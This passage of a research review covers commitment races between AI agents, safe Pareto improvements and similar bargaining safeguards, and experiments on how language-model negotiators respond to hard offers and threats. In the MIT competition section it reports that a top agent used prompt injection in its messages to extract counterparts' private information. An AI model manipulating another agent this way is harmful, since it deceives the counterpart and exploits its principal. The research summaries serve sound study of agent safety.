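| Each insists on the solution it prefers | 0.618 | 0.667 | No |

If the first party insists on 0.618, at most 0.618 remains for the second, which insists on 0.667, so they lose the whole deal over a difference of about 0.05. Both demands are defensible. The first party can argue that its solution gives each side the same share of its best outcome. The second can reply that moving from the Nash solution to the first party's would reduce the second party's gain by 7.3% while raising the first party's by only 7.0%.

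If they swapped standards, the first would ask for only 0.577 and the second for 0.618, with something left over. Sincere disagreement therefore causes a clash only when each side holds the standard that favours it. That will happen often if agents, like people, tend to find convenient standards convincing.

This small disagreement does so much harm because the parties are inflexible. If the first party used randomised acceptance, it would accept the second's demand almost 93% of the time. Kokotajlo's systems refuse every time and have also promised to punish each other, so they end up worse off than if they had never met.

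### Do only foolish agents race?

Yudkowsky rejected the step in the racing argument where the agent gives in. He argued that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. The other side gains nothing by committing earlier against an agent that uses randomised acceptance. He also found it suspicious that, under the racing argument, the agent that has thought less may come out ahead.

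Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents that deserve to be called rational, and said that such agents weren't consequentialists in his narrow sense. He worried about the systems people will actually build. The standard theories of rational choice tell an agent to respond as well as it can to what others are doing, and developers might build a system on one of those theories. A system might also learn to do this in training, because it works well in many settings, and get caught in a race before it learned anything better.

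This answer treats the problem as one of engineering, but Wei Dai, a researcher who had worked on it intermittently since 2009, doubted that the theory was settled either. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one simple game, and Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general method for making decisions. He thought there might be no clean solution, and that even very capable agents might try to win the race by committing as quickly and cleverly as they could, perhaps while also trading and cooperating. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

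Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could have a rule against letting others exploit it, alongside its ordinary reasoning about consequences. Aggressive commitments work only against agents that give in. If most agents have defences against exploitation, the aggressor mainly gets into fights, and others may join forces against it.

DiGiovanni replied that an exploiter can reason in the same way. It may decide that compromising with other agents' demands would reduce its bargaining power, and adopt its own rigid rule against settling for a fair share. Such an agent will carry out a threat even when doing so no longer benefits it. Adopting the rule needn't be stupid, since it may have looked profitable at the time. If the target has a rule against giving in, the exploiter doesn't gain, but the two still end up in conflict.

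Kokotajlo accepted this, and DiGiovanni concluded that they basically agreed on the point. Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic about how AI systems would get along, partly because human societies function even though people handle threats badly. Dai was less optimistic, because AI systems that learn from people might handle threats just as badly, and might face threats unlike any that people have dealt with. DiGiovanni also thought that such extreme commitments would probably be rare, but he wanted safeguards such as safe Pareto improvements in case they weren't.

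DiGiovanni's point is a direct objection to Yudkowsky's argument, because randomised acceptance can't deter an agent that committed without considering that response. Neither side had evidence about how many such agents there would be.

### Refusing to look

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have no reason to hurry. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, but it can choose when to read it, so it can avoid simulating the other agent and think for as long as it likes before committing. The other main deadline comes when its reasoning has become too long for anyone else to simulate in practice, which the post described as remote.

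Two agents that both refuse to look can still make incompatible demands, so the post proposed a penalty that grows with the overlap. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with a share x, where x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x is 47. With an overlap of two points, they lose six points in total.

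The extra penalty is meant to deter bluffing. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope that the other had asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if it was wrong. But the penalty also leaves agents with much less when they badly misjudge each other's claims. If each claimed 60% and left 40% for the other, both would end up with 20%. The post relied on superintelligent agents guessing each other's claims well.

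A day after publishing, its author had become less confident and put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to anyone who had become immovable without knowing about the exception. This would prevent pointless fights without encouraging anyone to become immovable, since the exception excludes those who knew about it. But if many agents reasoned this way, becoming immovable early and in ignorance would be advantageous after all, and the race could start again.

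The provider that locked its price before it knew anything about the company's agent is a small example. If every buyer accepts such a price, providers that lock early do well without having predicted how any particular buyer would respond, even though each acceptance looks harmless.

A commenter replied that refusal is aimed at whoever chose to become immovable, as with the robot built to demand $9. If greedy agents often hid behind immovable ones, others would learn to distrust all of them. The author thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but was no longer sure that they would. The post still defends its penalty as a way to stop small overlaps from turning into disasters, which is a much weaker claim than its title.

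### Public code and fixed mandates

Part of Kokotajlo's argument already applies to ordinary AI agents. A provider can publish its pricing code, and a buyer's agent that reads the code and picks the best response will pay 48. Providers therefore gain by publishing a lock before buyers set their limits, and buyers gain by setting limits before they read any code. Both have a reason to commit before they know much about the market.

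For most companies, though, acting that early isn't worthwhile. A company that caps its agent at 45 without looking at prices will lose worthwhile deals with providers whose costs are 46, as well as deals at regulated prices above its cap. If its cap conflicts with a provider's commitment, each side loses one deal, and either can rewrite its instructions or find another partner. Kokotajlo himself says that reputation usually outweighs the gains from bullying when the stakes are ordinary. Crawford's and Tatur's models fit these negotiations better than his story of war does, because principals can often override a mandate and counterparts rarely know whether the principals will do so.

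A limited form of prediction without contact is already practical. If the company's agent runs on a publicly available model, the provider can run the same model many times with instructions like those the company probably used, and see how high a price it accepts. The model's tendencies then influence the provider's price before the two agents exchange a message. If the model nearly always accepts high prices, the company has in effect lost the race before sending its agent. A model that reliably refuses them would give the company some of the advantage of having committed first, as long as the provider tests it and the company's private instructions don't change the result.

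The more alarming parts of the argument also require agents that can predict unfamiliar minds in detail, make irreversible changes to themselves, and threaten harm on a scale that no court or government could contain. A purchasing agent whose principal can replace it tomorrow can make a costly mistake by committing too early, but it can't lock its principal into a war.

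## Ways to keep clashing commitments from ending in conflict

If a provider has committed to a price of 48 and a company has committed to paying no more than 45, they lose a surplus of 10 that neither meant to give up. Each may have had good reasons to commit before it knew much about the other, so telling both to be more patient won't necessarily help. Researchers have proposed rules that the two sides could adopt beforehand to reduce the loss from a clash or let one of them back out.

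### Making a breakdown cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) define it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for principals who send representatives to play a game. By default, the principals tell their representatives to do their best in the original game, Γ. The principals could instead give them a modified game, Γˢ, with fewer options and different rewards. If Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives reach in Γ, and u gives the principals' true payoffs, then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ when u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal with certainty. The definition requires certainty because the principals may have no idea how their representatives will play.

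In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. If one sends an army to claim it and the other holds back, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both hold back, they get 1 each, and if both send armies, they fight a war that leaves each with −3. Each could also send only its leader to claim the desert, but an army would beat a leader, so by default neither does.

The countries agree in advance to raise no armies and to reward their representatives as if a clash between two leaders were a war. The representatives face the same rewards as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both representatives claim the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3.

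The same idea could work in commerce. Suppose the company and the provider disagree about a bill, and a lawsuit would cost each of them 6. They agree that if their agents can't settle, an arbitrator will predict the court's ruling for a fee of 1 each, and that both agents will still bargain as if failing to settle would cost each side 6. The agents then settle as often as before and on the same terms, and each principal saves 5 whenever the agents fail to settle. If the agents bargained as if failure cost only 1, they might hold out for more and fail more often.

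The weakness is that either side could cheat on its instructions. The provider gains if its agent secretly treats failure as a minor loss while the company's agent still treats it as a major one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026) that ruling this out requires detailed knowledge of how the other side's representative makes decisions, which seems impossible to get when the representative is a person with a stake in the result.

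A surrogate goal applies the idea to threats against one party. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld, who worked at the Center at the time. In the earlier example, the provider threatens to shut down the company's website, which would hurt both. The company could build its agent to care slightly more about a worthless file on the provider's server than about the website. The provider would then rather threaten the file, because deleting it wouldn't hurt the provider. If the agent refuses, the company loses only the file and the deal.

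Refusal now hurts the provider less, so the agent has to refuse more often to deter threats. With randomised acceptance, it can accept a demand of 8 at most five times in eight, down from five in six. But against a provider that would make a threat whatever the agent's policy, the company averages a gain of 1.25 instead of a loss of 5. This works only if the provider believes the agent really cares about the file.

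### Promises that others can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use promises that others can check afterwards, so nobody has to inspect anyone's motives. In one example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the small print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which leaves both of them less flexibility. If Alice credibly promises not to add loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist. In their example, each person's payoff is then exactly 1 higher, whatever the two demand on the other terms.

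They also propose token games, in which the parties first choose symbols and then act on the result as they agreed beforehand. Suppose two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, they share the seaway and each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. If both countries expect to get 5, no single compromise will satisfy them. Instead, each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. If both wrote "navy", they flip a coin to decide whether to share the seaway or fight, so each gets −4 on average.

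The other combinations also lead to agreed actions or lotteries. Every original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so no outcome gets worse and the countries have no new reason to choose differently. Observers can check that both countries follow the coin toss. But half the clashes still end in war, and the countries have to fight even though both would by then prefer to share.

An ordinary price negotiation leaves less room for improvement. Every successful translation deal already divides the whole surplus of 10, so the rules can't give one side more of it without giving the other less. Raising only the payoff from a clash would change the incentives to hold out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that when every outcome except the clash has the same total value, payments between the parties can't solve this problem,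 but a bet with an outsider can.

In a bet on the translation deal, if the agents' limits clash, the provider does the work anyway for 40 and the company pays the outsider 10. The provider and the company then gain nothing, just as if the deal had failed. The outsider pays in advance for the right to this 10. If it expects a clash 4% of the time, the failure rate in Dutta's example, it will pay up to 0.4. Splitting 0.4 equally raises each side's average gain from 4.8 to 5, so together they get the full value of the deal.

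The bet depends on finding an outsider who will price a negotiation between strangers. The two sides also have a reason to cheat the outsider by settling in secret. The scheme therefore requires that the two sides make no other commitments before the sale, and that the outsider has no influence on the talks.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested token games on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could argue over who should get the gains.

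### Who has reason to join

A change that would help everyone can still fail if the parties insist on different versions of it, or fear that agreeing to it will invite higher demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each party would agree to such a change. In the paper's model, each party submits a program that can read the code of the other party's program.

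In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. A renegotiation program keeps its original demand but adds a fallback. If the demands clash and both programs specify the same improvement, such as slot 3, the assistants take it. Otherwise, the result of the original demands stands.

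To avoid a new dispute over the fallback, each program can list several outcomes it would accept and adjust the list to the other program. The programs then choose from the outcomes on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party does at least as well by listing fallbacks that guarantee both sides a minimum. This minimum, which is 1 for each party here, is the least a party could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where no one can do better without someone else doing worse. If an assistant offers slot 3, the other principal gets no more than it would have by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness.

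This guarantee doesn't help in the simple translation deal, because giving in completely means the company pays 50, which is no better for it than having no deal. The guarantee helps when a clash does damage, such as when the provider would shut down the website, because the two sides could at least part without harm.

The result also assumes that the parties commit at the same time, read each other's code accurately, and don't expect anyone to punish them for offering a fallback. Any of these assumptions could fail in a real market.

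### Ruling out improvements by mistake

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no human to ask. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments.

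Another worry is that agents will demand more if breakdowns do less damage. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent's demand should be the same whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. Under a stricter test, the demand must match what the agent would have asked for if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, passes the first test and fails the stricter one. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter test is necessary.

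The Center plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer options, and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. It also plans to test whether models can recognise a safe Pareto improvement, and whether they suggest one when it would clearly help. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on the workflow and on what should count as a clear failure.

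The Center's researchers have informally found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may be rare, and he isn't sure that results from today's models will apply to later ones. The tests could still catch simple mistakes in commercial agents. For instance, an agent with a fixed rule against signing anything before the price is settled couldn't use most of the arrangements described here.

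### Waiting before a commitment binds

The boomerang protocol gives each party time to notice a clash. Parties post their commitments on a shared system, which records the time and makes each one binding only after a fixed waiting period. Until then, a party can withdraw its commitment.

Suppose the wait is an hour. The provider posts "nothing below 48" at 12:00, and the company posts "nothing above 45" at 12:01 without seeing the provider's message. Because the company's commitment becomes final later, the company may make its decision depend on the provider's, withdrawing its limit if the provider keeps its own. The provider can't do the same. If the provider keeps its limit, the company's lapses and they can trade at 48.

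Before the deadline, each side sends the system its final decision as a cryptographic hash, which hides the decision but prevents later changes. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment. This stops the provider from proving at 12:05 that it will never back down, which would start a new race.

An extra rule lets the sides look for a better deal while they wait. The company might offer 46 a month for two months' work, which would give the provider 12 instead of 8 and the company 8 instead of 2. The provider would give up its limit of 48 only if this offer became binding. To make that possible, the company can let the provider's earlier decision depend on its own later one.

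The protocol's main weakness is that parties still gain by racing to commit first. The provider gets 8 of the 10 because it posted a minute earlier. The company might also keep its limit and hope that the provider backs down. A related problem, described by the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that a party known to withdraw when demands clash invites higher demands, so it may prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

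The protocol also fails if parties can easily commit somewhere else. A provider could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to submit the matching hash. If the intermediary kept the details secret, nobody could cancel the commitment, yet everyone would believe it.

### Paying to withdraw

Levelled commitment contracts let a party leave a signed deal by paying a penalty. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed them for automated negotiation, where either side may receive a better offer later.

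In one example, a buyer who waits can expect another supplier to offer a price from 0 to 100, with every price equally likely. The supplier can expect another customer to offer from 0 to 110. The averages are 50 and 55. The buyer won't sign a fully binding contract above 50 and the supplier won't sign one below 55, so they can't make a deal.

Now suppose they sign at 52.5, but the buyer can leave by paying the supplier 30, and the supplier can leave by paying the buyer 20. The supplier has to decide first. The buyer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, and the supplier leaves if it finds one above about 87. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the supplier's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each can still take an exceptionally good offer, and the penalty compensates the other party.

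However, each side may wait for the other to leave first. If the supplier were sure that the buyer would stay, it would do better to pay its penalty of 20 and leave for any price above 72.5. Because the buyer might leave and pay it 30, the supplier stays unless it is offered more than 87. Some contracts therefore survive even though ending them would make the two sides better off in total. Sandholm and Lesser show that levelled contracts can still do at least as well as binding ones if the value of outside offers is limited, because a high enough penalty then makes a contract fully binding.

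If a contract lets either party leave by paying a penalty, neither has to prove why it is leaving. An agent can also bid on a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins. A contract could instead list every event that would release a party, but nobody can foresee them all, and a party may lie about an event that only it can observe.

A priced exit can remove one reason for a disagreement between 48 and 45, though it won't settle the disagreement. If the company capped its agent at 45 because a cheaper rival might appear next week, it could sign at 48 and pay to leave if one does.

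### Programs that read one another

Two programs can also each commit to cooperate if the other does. The simplest version cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so even a harmless difference in the code prevents a deal. A more flexible version simulates the other program and copies its choice. It also has a small probability of cooperating unconditionally, which keeps the two from simulating each other forever.

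In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) use such programs to deal with secrets. In their example, a country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that its rival could attack. So the country refuses the inspection, and the rival, doubting its strength, makes an offer so low that the two go to war.

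A program can solve this by revealing the information only to another program that will keep to an agreed peaceful settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible deal, including any efficient one, can then be stable as long as it gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. Ordinary disclosure can't always achieve this, because the other side may exploit what it learns.

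This would help a buyer's agent tell whether a high price reflects high costs or extraction. Suppose the provider's accounts prove that the work costs 46, which makes 48 an equal split, but also reveal that the provider urgently needs cash. The provider could show the accounts only to a program that will accept 48 once it sees that cost and won't use the need for cash to push the price down.

However, the theorem shows only that such deals are possible, and the parties still have to choose one. They also need proof that the published code controls each agent, and sharing the code could give away the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment that releases only their decisions, but acknowledge that current AI systems lack the necessary transparency. Openness can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as the Center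 on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out.

### What today's trading agents could use

| Arrangement | What the parties must verify | Who must adopt it | Timing | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that treat a cheap breakdown as costly | How each agent values failure | Both sides | Before bargaining | Rarely between strangers |
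| Promises checked afterwards | What each side did | Both, or one for a simple promise | Before bargaining | Yes, in simple cases |
| Boomerang protocol | Posting times and final decisions | Everyone on the platform | A shared clock | If a marketplace requires it |
| Levelled commitment | Withdrawal and payment | Both sides | Penalties set at signing | Yes |
| Programs that read one another | That the published code is in control | Both sides | Simultaneous in the basic models | Only for simple programs |
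| Conditional disclosure | The code and the private facts | Both sides | Simultaneous in the basic model | Not directly |

Levelled commitment is the easiest to use because companies already charge cancellation fees. Two purchasing agents can negotiate the fees along with the price, and a payment service can hold the money. Promises to avoid hidden clauses or to use a cheaper arbitrator are also practical, because a court can check whether they were kept. The stricter agreement, under which the agents keep treating failure as a serious loss, is much harder to enforce.

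A marketplace already controls the clock and the messages, so it could make the boomerang protocol a condition of trading. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends safe Pareto improvements to an outside designer like this, who chooses which game others will play. A marketplace could also replace conditional disclosure with an auditor who reads the provider's accounts and reports only whether the work costs at least 46. The AI agents would have to trust the auditor, a need that DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs are meant to avoid, but they wouldn't have to understand each other's code.

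Nearly all of these arrangements must be in place before the commitments clash. A purchasing agent that meets an unfamiliar provider whose final price is 48 will often have none of them, and must rely on its own policy for responding to the demand.

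## How current AI agents respond to hard offers

Most companies won't have written such a policy. They will give a language model a budget and a few lines of instructions, so its answer to a hard offer will depend largely on how its developer trained it. Researchers have run more than 200,000 negotiations with models like this, mostly between one model and another. The models close deals readily, but often on worse terms than they could have had.

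*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a purpose-built statistical program in the same trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players take turns proposing a swap, which the other two can only accept or refuse. Each proposal is therefore a small take-it-or-leave-it offer, although the game continues after a refusal.

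The statistical program, called a Bayesian agent, estimates what the chips are worth to the others, updates its estimates after each answer, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. In the three-colour version, people captured 59% and GPT-4o captured 62%.

People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts in different ways. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have cost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

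A Bayesian agent accepts any swap that leaves it even slightly better off, so those refusals happened only when the proposer had misjudged what the agent could gain, not because the agent was punishing greed. It presses hard when proposing and accepts any worthwhile offer when responding. That works when agents take turns proposing, but a buyer's agent that only ever responded this way would end up with almost nothing.

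Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how much a Bayesian agent could have taken from GPT-4o. Both language models date from 2024.

### Hard-nosed and friendly agents

For a competition at MIT, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated against each other 180,098 times. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pushing the agent's own interests).

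Warm agents closed more deals but on worse terms, while dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but deadlocked more often. Across all talks, including failed ones, warm agents still did better because they failed less often. In negotiations over price alone, dominant agents also claimed more on average against these counterparts, even counting their extra failures.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The company that can't find another translator is in roughly this position.

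Walsh also reports that one of the agents best at claiming value used prompt injection, putting instructions in its messages to make counterparts reveal private information. A provider that used this method to learn that the company would pay 50 could set its "final" price accordingly.

Participants chose their own wording, so the warm agents may have differed from the others in ways besides warmth. A dominant agent could also back down at any point, so it wasn't committed to anything.

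Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a field trial, found much less effect from tough instructions. For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Some employees asked for friendly bargaining, while others wanted their agents to haggle hard. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

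Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers or buyers. The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect that 180,000 negotiations would reveal. It also took place among colleagues, in a market that Anthropic hadn't designed to be especially competitive. Still, the result suggests that the price a principal gives its agent may matter more than the tone the principal requests.

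### The power of the first price

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated car sales. The buyer and seller negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers told the buyer, the seller, both or neither how the other side ranked its priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They used the model Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

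Knowing the buyer's priorities didn't help the seller. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, informed sellers averaged 0.40 and uninformed sellers averaged 0.45. Buyers averaged 0.72 against informed sellers and 0.65 against uninformed ones. The models' written reasoning showed that they usually understood what the other side wanted, but the sellers used this knowledge to please the buyer without asking for enough in return.

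The final price was closely related to the first price anyone proposed, and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. The researchers didn't assign the opening prices at random, so something else about those negotiations could explain part of the link. But if opening prices do influence the final price, a provider facing such an agent can do well without binding itself, by opening at 48 while staying willing to accept 42.

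Smaller models can be erratic in how they open and concede. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a deal was possible at any price from $225,000 to $235,000. When the two sides could exchange only numbers, every model acting as the buyer opened at $225,000. People opened near the middle and usually settled at about $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini conceded early, while GPT-4o-mini, as a seller, held to its price more rigidly than people did.

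Agents can also accept an offer too early, without looking for alternatives. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which simulates a market with AI agents on both sides, found that agents were biased towards the first proposal they received. An agent with this bias might accept 48 before a rival's offer of 47 arrived.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

An agent that gives in too easily usually gets its principal a smaller share of the surplus. In the worst case, it signs a contract that leaves the principal worse off than no contract. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how often this happens in supply chains. A buyer that privately knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a total payment with the seller. They had up to ten rounds, and neither earned anything if they failed to agree.

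Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The prompt told them to reject any contract that would lose them money. The three flagship models always avoided such contracts, and the three mid-tier models agreed to them 0.6% of the time. The three older or weaker models agreed to them 19.2% of the time, and one of these, GPT-4o-mini, did so 36.2% of the time. In most of these cases the buyer had overestimated what it would earn by reselling the goods, so arithmetic errors probably explain more of them than giving in to pressure does. Ordinary software could check the figures before an agent signs.

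Stronger models also leave negotiations in which no deal could benefit both sides. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced TERMS-Bench in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. In this test, a model bargains over a price with a counterpart that follows fixed rules. They ran 1,800 negotiations for each of 13 models, and in a third of these the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. Twelve models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the other did so about once in 600.

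When a worthwhile deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal more than 90% of the time. Their shares of the surplus varied much more, from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, counting failed talks as zero. GPT-4o-mini reached only 52% of the possible deals and got 19% of the surplus. It had also often accepted losing contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment, so a weak agent can both miss good deals and accept bad ones.

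Most models did worst against the "adversarial" counterpart, which bargained hard and used pressuring language. They also got less when a counterpart's messages revealed its attitude than when the messages were neutral. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to make needless concessions and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

However, the adversarial counterpart isn't committed, because its rules let it move gradually towards its true limit. An agent can gain by waiting for it to move, but not by waiting for a provider locked at 48.

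### When a weak agent meets a strong one

The risk of a bad deal also depends on which model the other side uses. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, using GPT-3.5 as the buyer raised the average payment by 2.1%, or about $30,000, since the products included homes. Weaker sellers lost more, selling to DeepSeek-R1 for 7% to 14% less than the baseline. These comparisons cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so they leave out losses from failed talks.

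Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller than that of the buyers who got the largest discounts. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with very little money needs a large discount to stay within its budget. But some buyers also revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price. A company that tells its agent it may spend up to 50 could find that the agent accepts 48 as a good price.

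Zhu and colleagues also found deadlocks, in which a buyer kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. This happened most with weaker buyers on low budgets. The lowest budget was only 80% of the wholesale cost, so no deal could respect both sides' limits and the buyer should have left. Deadlocks at that budget happened because the buyer failed to end the talks, not because it was too firm, and they wasted time without losing a worthwhile deal.

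Stronger models did better in Anthropic's trial as well. For the same item, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet participants gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings, so a principal whose agent gives in too easily may never find out.

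### Ultimatums, threats and published code

Ultimatum games are closer to a final offer, because the responder can't bargain. People often refuse low offers in these games, and early language models behaved much like people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies, cites a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-era models with data from 88,595 people. Across several games, including the ultimatum game, the models' behavior was on average statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person, though the models showed more concern for others.

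A model's refusals can also depend on factors unrelated to the offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models less than half of various sums of money. Most models refused more often when the researchers had steered them towards sadness or disgust. Some experiments have found the same pattern in people, and the paper suggests that the models may have learned it from descriptions of those experiments.

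That possibility makes ultimatum games a weaker guide to how agents behave in commerce. For instance, the prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes the task as an experiment called the Ultimatum Game. A model trained on accounts of such experiments might refuse an offer of 2 out of 10 in the game and still accept a price of 48 in what looks like an ordinary purchase.

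Principals might not object to an agent that refuses unfair offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people considered it no less appropriate for a language model than for a person to refuse a low offer on someone's behalf. But they were judging the refusal itself, and might feel differently if it lost them a useful deal.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model's user. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumours. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. An example of a pointless threat is "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking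 pineapple pizzas".

The researchers suspect that in training text, someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. They changed their prompts to reduce both tendencies, so their later results don't show how models behave by default. The models they describe are also from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. But an agent that gives in to a pointless threat isn't comparing the demand with what would happen if it refused, which is the first step in handling any ultimatum.

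*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) comes closest to testing commitment by code. In it, models write programs that read each other's code before choosing a move. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs, so they could probably understand published code that commits a provider to a price. The score doesn't show whether they would accept that price.

### An experiment that would isolate precommitment

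None of these experiments separates a deliberate commitment from other reasons for a fixed price. In an ultimatum game, the rules, not the proposer, make the offer final. The missing experiment would keep the price the same and change only the reason it was final.

An agent could, for example, receive the translation offer at 48, with no rival provider and only one chance to reply. Different agents would see different explanations, with code or documents to support all but the last:

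| Why the price is 48 | Could a known policy of refusing have prevented the demand? |
|---|---|
| A regulator set it | No |
| A random draw set it | No |
| The provider locked it before it knew anything about this buyer | Not this buyer's policy alone |
| The provider locked it after testing the buyer's model and finding that it accepts 48 | Yes |
| The provider says it is final but offers no proof | Yes, if the provider is bluffing |

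The prompt should look like an ordinary purchase and never mention a game. Researchers could repeat it at prices from 42 to 49 and find the worst price that the agent accepts more than half the time. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure for ultimatum offers, with 100 runs of each version. An agent that accepted a price of 48 equally often in every row would be ignoring where the demand came from. Falk and colleagues found that people take this into account.

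A second stage would let providers' agents test the buyer's model before deciding whether to lock their prices. This would show whether the buyer's refusals deter providers from locking prices. A single reply can't show that, because the provider has already chosen its price by then.

### How far instructions help

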